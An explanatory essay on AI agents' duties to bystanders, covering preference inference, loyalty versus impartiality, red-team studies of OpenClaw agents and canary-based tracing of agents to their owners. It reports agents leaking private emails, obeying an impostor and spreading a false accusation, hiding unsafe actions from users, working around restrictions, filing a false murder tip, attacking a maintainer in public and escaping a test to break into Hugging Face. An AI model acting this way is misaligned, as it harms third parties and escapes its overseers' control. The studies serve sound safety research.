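A considerate agent needs some idea of what other people want, but it often can't ask everyone. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) points out that a room contains evidence about the people who use it. If a fragile vase in the middle of a busy room is unbroken, people have probably been taking care to walk round it.

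Their method resembles inverse planning, except that the program never sees anybody act. It sees one snapshot and infers what must have happened before:

P(preferences | state) ∝ P(state | preferences) × P(preferences)

To calculate P(state | preferences), the program takes the ways someone with those preferences might have behaved over a certain period and adds up the probabilities of those that would have left the room as it is.

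Suppose the vase stands on the shortest route to the door, and the program initially gives a 50% chance that the residents care about it. The vase survives the week with probability 0.99 if they care and 0.05 if they don't. Finding it intact raises the probability that they care to 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.025), or about 0.95.

In one of the researchers' gridworlds, a robot whose only stated goal was to reach a door went straight through the vase, but it went around the vase once the inferred preferences were added. In another, a robot with no stated goal inferred from apples in a basket that people wanted apples picked, so it collected more.

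The method failed when the vase stood in a corner where nobody would have walked. A vase there would survive whether or not people cared about it, so its survival gave the robot no reason to protect it. The robot also had to know how its small world worked and roughly how long people had been acting in it. Lindner, Shah and colleagues removed some of these restrictions in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) by training neural networks to work backwards from a state. In simulation, their program could reproduce certain movement skills from a single snapshot of a body performing them.

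A software agent can sometimes infer what people in an office want from their calendars and files. A colleague who has had no Friday afternoon meetings in two years has probably been avoiding them, and an agent could notice this before it moves a meeting there. A folder that people back up every night probably matters to someone. A folder that nobody has opened since 2019 might be rubbish, or it might hold records that the firm must keep for ten years, and an agent can't tell which from the lack of activity.

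Surroundings also reflect the preferences of whoever could arrange them. If a manager fills a junior employee's Fridays with meetings, an agent that reads the employee's calendar may wrongly infer that she likes working late on Fridays. Inferring preferences from surroundings is most useful for spotting things an agent should ask about before changing, and riskier for deciding what people want done.

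### Loyalty or impartial concern?

Even with better inference, someone would still have to choose w. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes the two extremes in *Human Compatible* (2019), using the example of a household robot, Robbie, and its owner, Harriet.

In one story, Harriet has a meeting with a secretary-general on the evening of her wedding anniversary, so her robot, Robbie, tampers with a computer system to delay the secretary-general's plane. This helps Harriet but harms the other passengers. A robot that serves her preferences would never try such a scheme if she cared about other people, but would have no reason to hold back if she didn't. Laws would restrain it only partly, because a capable machine trying to please its owner will look for ways around them.

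In the other story, Robbie the robot counts everyone equally. Harriet comes home hungry after a long day and asks for dinner. Robbie tells her that people in South Sudan need help more urgently, and leaves. Few people would buy such a robot. Russell still wants machines to take everyone's preferences into account, and he thinks a machine loyal only to its owner would be too dangerous.

The case for loyalty to the user is strong when the question is whose goals an agent should serve. People can delegate only to someone they trust to be on their side, and an agent that secretly weighs its user's interests against the world's uses a power nobody gave it. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that has to buy a phonograph for under $500. It finds two identical ones and picks the more expensive one because that seller is committed to ending animal cruelty and the agent's training favours that cause.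 A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The user might have been happy to pay extra for the animals, but the agent should have asked before spending more of the user's money.

A loyal agent also makes fewer guesses about strangers. An agent that tries to protect the public good without being asked could be wrong about what the public wants, and if millions of people use the same model, it would make the same mistake everywhere. If agents are loyal, each side of a negotiation can at least have an agent of its own.

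But many people on the other side have no agent and don't know that a negotiation is happening. Impartial concern starts from the premise that the colleague's six hours of lost work are as bad as six hours of the user's, and that owning an agent doesn't make a person matter more. A user's small gain therefore can't justify a stranger's large loss. This doesn't require agents to treat everyone identically, since a doctor can believe that all lives are equal and still look after her own patients first.

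Loyal users also have a selfish reason to accept limits. Suppose that everybody has an agent and that each person is the user in one encounter and the bystander in another. The results for one person, using the values of plans A and B, are:

| Your agent | Everyone else's agents choose A | Everyone else's agents choose B |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses A | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Chooses B | 8 − 6 = 2 | 8 − 1 = 7 |

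You gain 2 by having an agent that chooses A, whatever other people's agents do. If everyone reasons this way, each person gets 4 instead of 7. Driverless cars create the same problem, because a selfish setting is attractive to each passenger. Competition between developers will not solve it, because the best-selling agent may be the one that makes outsiders worse off.

A minimum standard that applied to every agent would remove the trap, and agents would not have to be impartial. It could require them not to deceive third parties, not to destroy other people's property without permission, and to ask when serious harm is plausible and a message would settle whether it would happen. Within those limits, an agent could still bargain hard and buy the cheaper phonograph.

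Developers' documents already contain parts of a common minimum standard for how agents should treat bystanders. But a company that writes a standard for its own models has paying users to satisfy, and bystanders aren't its customers. People who never use an agent gain nothing from plan A and would bear the burden every time, so they have the most to gain from a common minimum and the least influence over any one company's decisions.

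## How have software agents misjudged people outside the task?

An agent can follow its developer's rules about third parties only if it can tell who they are. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that often could not tell. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents by email and on the chat service Discord, and tried to make them misbehave.

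The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging accounts. Each had its own virtual machine, where it could run commands and rewrite its instructions. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Every agent had an *owner*, its principal, who set it up and controlled its permissions. The researchers call anyone else who interacts with an agent a *non-owner*. A non-owner may be an attacker or a bystander who deserves consideration, and the agent has to work out which.

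### What non-owners obtained

The agents did most of what non-owners asked if it didn't look harmful, even when the owner gained nothing. One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, with the senders' addresses and subject lines. It then gave him the full text of nine. The people who wrote those emails had no say in this and no way of knowing about it.

In another test, the researchers planted invented private details in the mailbox of an agent called Jarvis. The agent refused to give a non-owner its fictional owner's Social Security number, but disclosed it, along with a bank account number and medical details, when he asked for whole emails instead. It also gave him a list of conversations, including one that contained a personal secret about someone other than the owner.

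Jarvis apparently reacted to how sensitive the request sounded. It needed to consider what the reply would reveal, who the information was about, and whether the reader was entitled to it.

Other failures affected a wider range of people:

| What an agent did | Who was affected |
|---|---|
| Disabled its own email program to protect a non-owner's secret, but left the email on the server | Its owner |
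| Named six researchers in a public post without asking them | The six researchers |
| Removed people from a Discord server because a non-owner had listed them as banned | The people removed |
| Exchanged messages with another agent for at least nine days at a non-owner's request | The owner paying for the computing |
| Emailed its contacts an accusation against a named person, at the request of someone posing as its owner | The accused person and everyone who got the email |

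The agent made two separate mistakes in the false accusation, which the researchers tested after the main two weeks. It accepted the impostor as its owner, and it treated the impostor's word as enough reason to tell everyone in an address book that somebody was dangerous. Even the real owner's word would have been weak evidence for that, because the authority to give an agent instructions doesn't make an owner's claims about other people true.

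### An objection with no end

One of the six researchers named in the public post complained to the agent, Ash, that it had violated his privacy. Ash apologised and offered a proportionate remedy, removing his name. The researcher rejected that offer and each larger one. Ash deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files, then agreed to leave the server and told other users that it would stop responding to them, but it refused to delete its whole memory file.

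Ash's owner ended the episode by telling Ash that the server belonged to it and that it could remove anyone who wanted it to leave. Ash immediately agreed to stay.

The complaint was good evidence that Ash should not have published the name, but it did not justify abandoning Ash's other users. The researcher was deliberately testing how far guilt would push the agent, but a sincere complaint could have had the same result. An agent that cannot judge when it has done enough should take the dispute to its owner much earlier.

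### What the agents refused

The paper also describes five tests in which the agents did not give in. They would not forge the sender's address on an email or spread a malicious message to other agents. After disclosing emails to a non-owner, Jarvis refused to alter the stored copies for him.

In one case, a researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Mira did so, but Doug refused. When they later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the requests looked like an attempt to probe their systems. Mira then said it would stop complying with that researcher's file requests.

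Doug and Mira also correctly rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts, but their check was unsound. They checked by messaging the owner's Discord account to ask whether it was genuine. A thief in control of that account would also have said yes, so the answer was no evidence either way. The agents then treated each other's agreement as confirmation, although both were relying on the same account.

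### No stakeholder model

Shapira and colleagues trace many of these failures to the lack of a *stakeholder model*, a system's representation of whom it serves, deals with, and may affect, and what it owes to each. Without one, they argue, an agent tends to satisfy whoever is speaking "most urgently, recently, or coercively".

Part of the difficulty is that the owner's instructions, a stranger's email and a document from the web all reach a language model as one sequence of *tokens*, the small pieces it divides text into. A setup file can name the owner, but the model can't verify from the text alone that a message comes from that person. The researchers therefore regard vulnerability to hidden instructions in outside text as a structural weakness, not just a bug.

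The agents had some sense of people's roles. When a non-owner asked Doug to arrange a meeting with its owner, Doug became suspicious and refused, but disclosed the owner's private email address in the process. Doug seems to have had an incomplete model of its stakeholders, with some idea of whom it served but a poor grasp of its obligations to him.

Better engineering could prevent some of the failures without improving the agent's judgment. If the mail program released messages only to the owner's verified account, neither mailbox would have leaked. But access controls would not have protected the six researchers, because Ash was allowed to publish posts and failed to consider the people named in one. The diagnosis is therefore most convincing for people who are absent. If an agent serves whoever pressures it most, people who don't know it exists are at a disadvantage because they can't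 pressure it.

The study's eleven main cases and five refusals can't show how common such failures are, because the participants were looking for weaknesses and did not record every attempt that failed. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The agents were also early prototypes with unusually broad permissions, and the people testing them were often their owners' colleagues. Mira explained that it had trusted the researcher partly because of their earlier conversation about research, which is a more reasonable mistake in a laboratory than with a stranger.

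### Harm without an attacker

Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, measured what agents do when nobody is trying to trick them. They gave agents simple tasks and simulated everyday errors, such as a missing file or a web page that no longer exists. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an error (65%), the agent did something unsafe that the researchers rated medium or high severity. In half of those cases, it did not tell the user.

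That total includes damage to the user's own computer, so it isn't a rate of harm to bystanders. The researchers separately counted contact with third parties that the user had not authorised and the task did not clearly need. In one task, the user wanted a file from a named researcher's website, but the page was missing. GPT-5 produced very different results depending on the agent software around it.

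| Agent software | Runs with unauthorised contact, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| HAL Generalist Agent | 65 |
| Codex | 40 |
| Magentic-One | 8 |
| Claw Code | 0 |

The software around a model can therefore matter a great deal to bystanders. The zero for Claw Code doesn't mean it is generally restrained, because it produced such contact in 5 of 18 runs when a file was missing from the user's own computer. The counts are approximate because a language model did most of the labelling. The agents sent their messages through a simulated email tool.

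When a web page is missing, its author may have moved the file by accident or removed it on purpose. Searching for copies goes against her wishes only if she meant to remove it. The error message doesn't show which happened, but an agent can tell the user that the page is gone and ask what to do. Raising the model's reasoning effort did not make unsafe behaviour less frequent.

An agent's search for a missing file can also lead to trouble offline. While the team was preparing the study, a user asked an agent only for a text file. The agent looked for it on a researcher's website, where it didn't exist, then went through the text files in that researcher's public code collections. One contained questions from an AI safety test, including requests for help with making a bioweapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account the agent was using, and the matter eventually reached the university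 administration and campus security.

Jha and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks for safety and reliability miss this kind of failure. Some recent tests do put agents among several people. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAgentSafety has more than 350 tasks that use real tools such as browsers and messaging, and some of the tasks involve other users. A benchmark for bystanders would also need to score what happened to each person affected.

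The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary use. The incident does show that simulating the target network doesn't protect people outside it if the agent can reach them.

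### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about a real unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. It was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page described a killing and had a form for tips.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page did not describe a perpetrator. The model's instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

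The model had the text of the page, which made clear that the crime was real and that the police wanted information from witnesses. The model had witnessed nothing, and it could have inferred that the tip might waste detectives' time, give the victim's family false hope, and bring an innocent person under suspicion.

To avoid this, the model only had to recognise that people would receive its submissions. Nobody who receives police tips wants invented evidence, so the task required no subtle judgment about intentions, of the kind a driverless car makes when it works out whether a particular woman wants to cross. The ban on destructive submissions should also have been enough, since a false witness statement in a murder case is destructive in any ordinary sense.

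The people affected didn't know about the tip, so they couldn't object. The website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". In a statement quoted by Fortune, they also said unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators".

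Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact". That fairly describes the outcome in Philadelphia, where a spam filter stopped the tip, but a detective might have read it if the message had been more plausible or the filter weaker.

Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. The false tip seems different, because nothing was blocking the model in the published account. Training an agent to stop at obstacles would not by itself teach it when not to submit a form that anyone can use. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, which keeps those tests from affecting outsiders.

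### An attack and a thank-you note

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the library's code, as he describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). He closed the request because the project required a human contributor who understood the change. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice. Shambaugh could not tell who was behind the agent.

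The agent had the maintainer's stated reason and his public record as a programmer. If a rule requires every maintainer to close such a request, fair and prejudiced maintainers will both close it, so the closure is not evidence of prejudice. The agent could more sensibly have inferred that a volunteer was applying his project's policy, and that a public attack might damage his reputation.

Shambaugh could reply in public, and the agent later posted an apology. But he couldn't ask its owner to restrain it, because he didn't know who the owner was.

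On Christmas Day 2025, Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, received an email from an agent thanking him for his work. The agent was part of AI Village, a public experiment whose organisers had asked a group of agents to perform random acts of kindness. Pike was furious and said so publicly. The software developer Simon Willison reconstructed the episode shortly afterwards.

The agent had plenty of information about Pike's career, but this was poor evidence of whether he would welcome praise from a machine. Asking him would not have solved the problem, because the question would also have been an unsolicited email. An agent can ask a colleague about moving a meeting because they already have business with each other, but a stranger has not agreed to answer its questions. If a thousand agents each send a stranger one polite question, they can fill that person's inbox.

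The decision therefore belonged with the organisers, who could have ruled out unsolicited email before the agents started but did so only after the complaints. Pike could at least tell which project had contacted him, and he had a large audience. Somebody less well known might have complained without anyone noticing.

### When every user has an agent

An agent working loyally for one person can also leave others worse off. In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara and colleagues simulated four settings with shared resources. The group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone.

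This fits the earlier example, in which each agent chooses the best plan for its own user and everyone ends up with 4 instead of 7. Giving each bystander their own agent evidently doesn't reliably protect them. This doesn't prove that loyalty is the cause, because a single agent can also coordinate more easily. It also doesn't follow that everyone should share one agent, since that agent's mistakes would affect the whole group.

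### Tracing an agent to its owner

Shambaugh's difficulty is general. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain that the evidence about an agent is split between parties who can't see each other's part. A person who receives abusive messages can see the messages and the account that sent them. The company hosting the language model can see the model's input and output and the customer account responsible, but not what the agent does elsewhere.

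In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Even though Hugging Face had its own investigators and detected and contained the attack, the traffic gave it no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source. The two companies made the connection only when their separate investigations converged.

Chocron and colleagues propose joining the two halves with a *canary*, a distinctive signal placed in something the agent will read.

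1. The person affected reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body places the canary in the agent's path, for example by including an invented reference code in a reply to it.
3. It notes when the agent reads the reply, then sends the code and a narrow time window to the company hosting the model.
4. The company searches its logs for the code and finds the matching session and account.

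The company can then warn the owner, or restrict or suspend the agent. The person who complained may never need to learn the owner's name, which is important because some people would use a tracing system to identify someone they wanted to harass. To address that risk, the proposed system would accept only authorised requests and keep a record of them.

A random code works because accidental matches are unlikely. Six characters, each a capital letter or a digit, allow about 2.2 billion combinations. If a million sessions in the time window each contained one such random code, the chance that any of them matched a given code by accident would be about 1 in 2,000.

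An owner who wants to avoid detection could have a program reword everything before the model receives it, which would remove the code. For such cases, the researchers use the meaning of the content, such as an unusual combination of subject and tone in a phone call. If each property occurs in a tenth of all sessions and the properties are independent, a set of six would match about one session in a million by accident. With nine, the chance of any accidental match among a million sessions would be about one in a thousand. The owner can remove these properties too, but the agent then loses information it needs for its task.

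Chocron and colleagues report that, in their experiments, codes gave near-perfect detection when the owner wasn't trying to hide, and meaning-based canaries gave robust results when the owner was. Both methods depend on a company that hosts the model, keeps logs and cooperates honestly, so they don't work on an agent whose owner runs the model on their own computers.

The agent must also still be reading something that the authorised body can influence. The agent that attacked Shambaugh probably was, since it was still responding on public pages. This condition would have been much harder to meet in Philadelphia, where the model filled in one form and moved on. The police could in principle have shown every visitor to the site a different code in advance, but somebody would still have had to notice the false tip, and the company hosting the model would have had to keep its logs from July.
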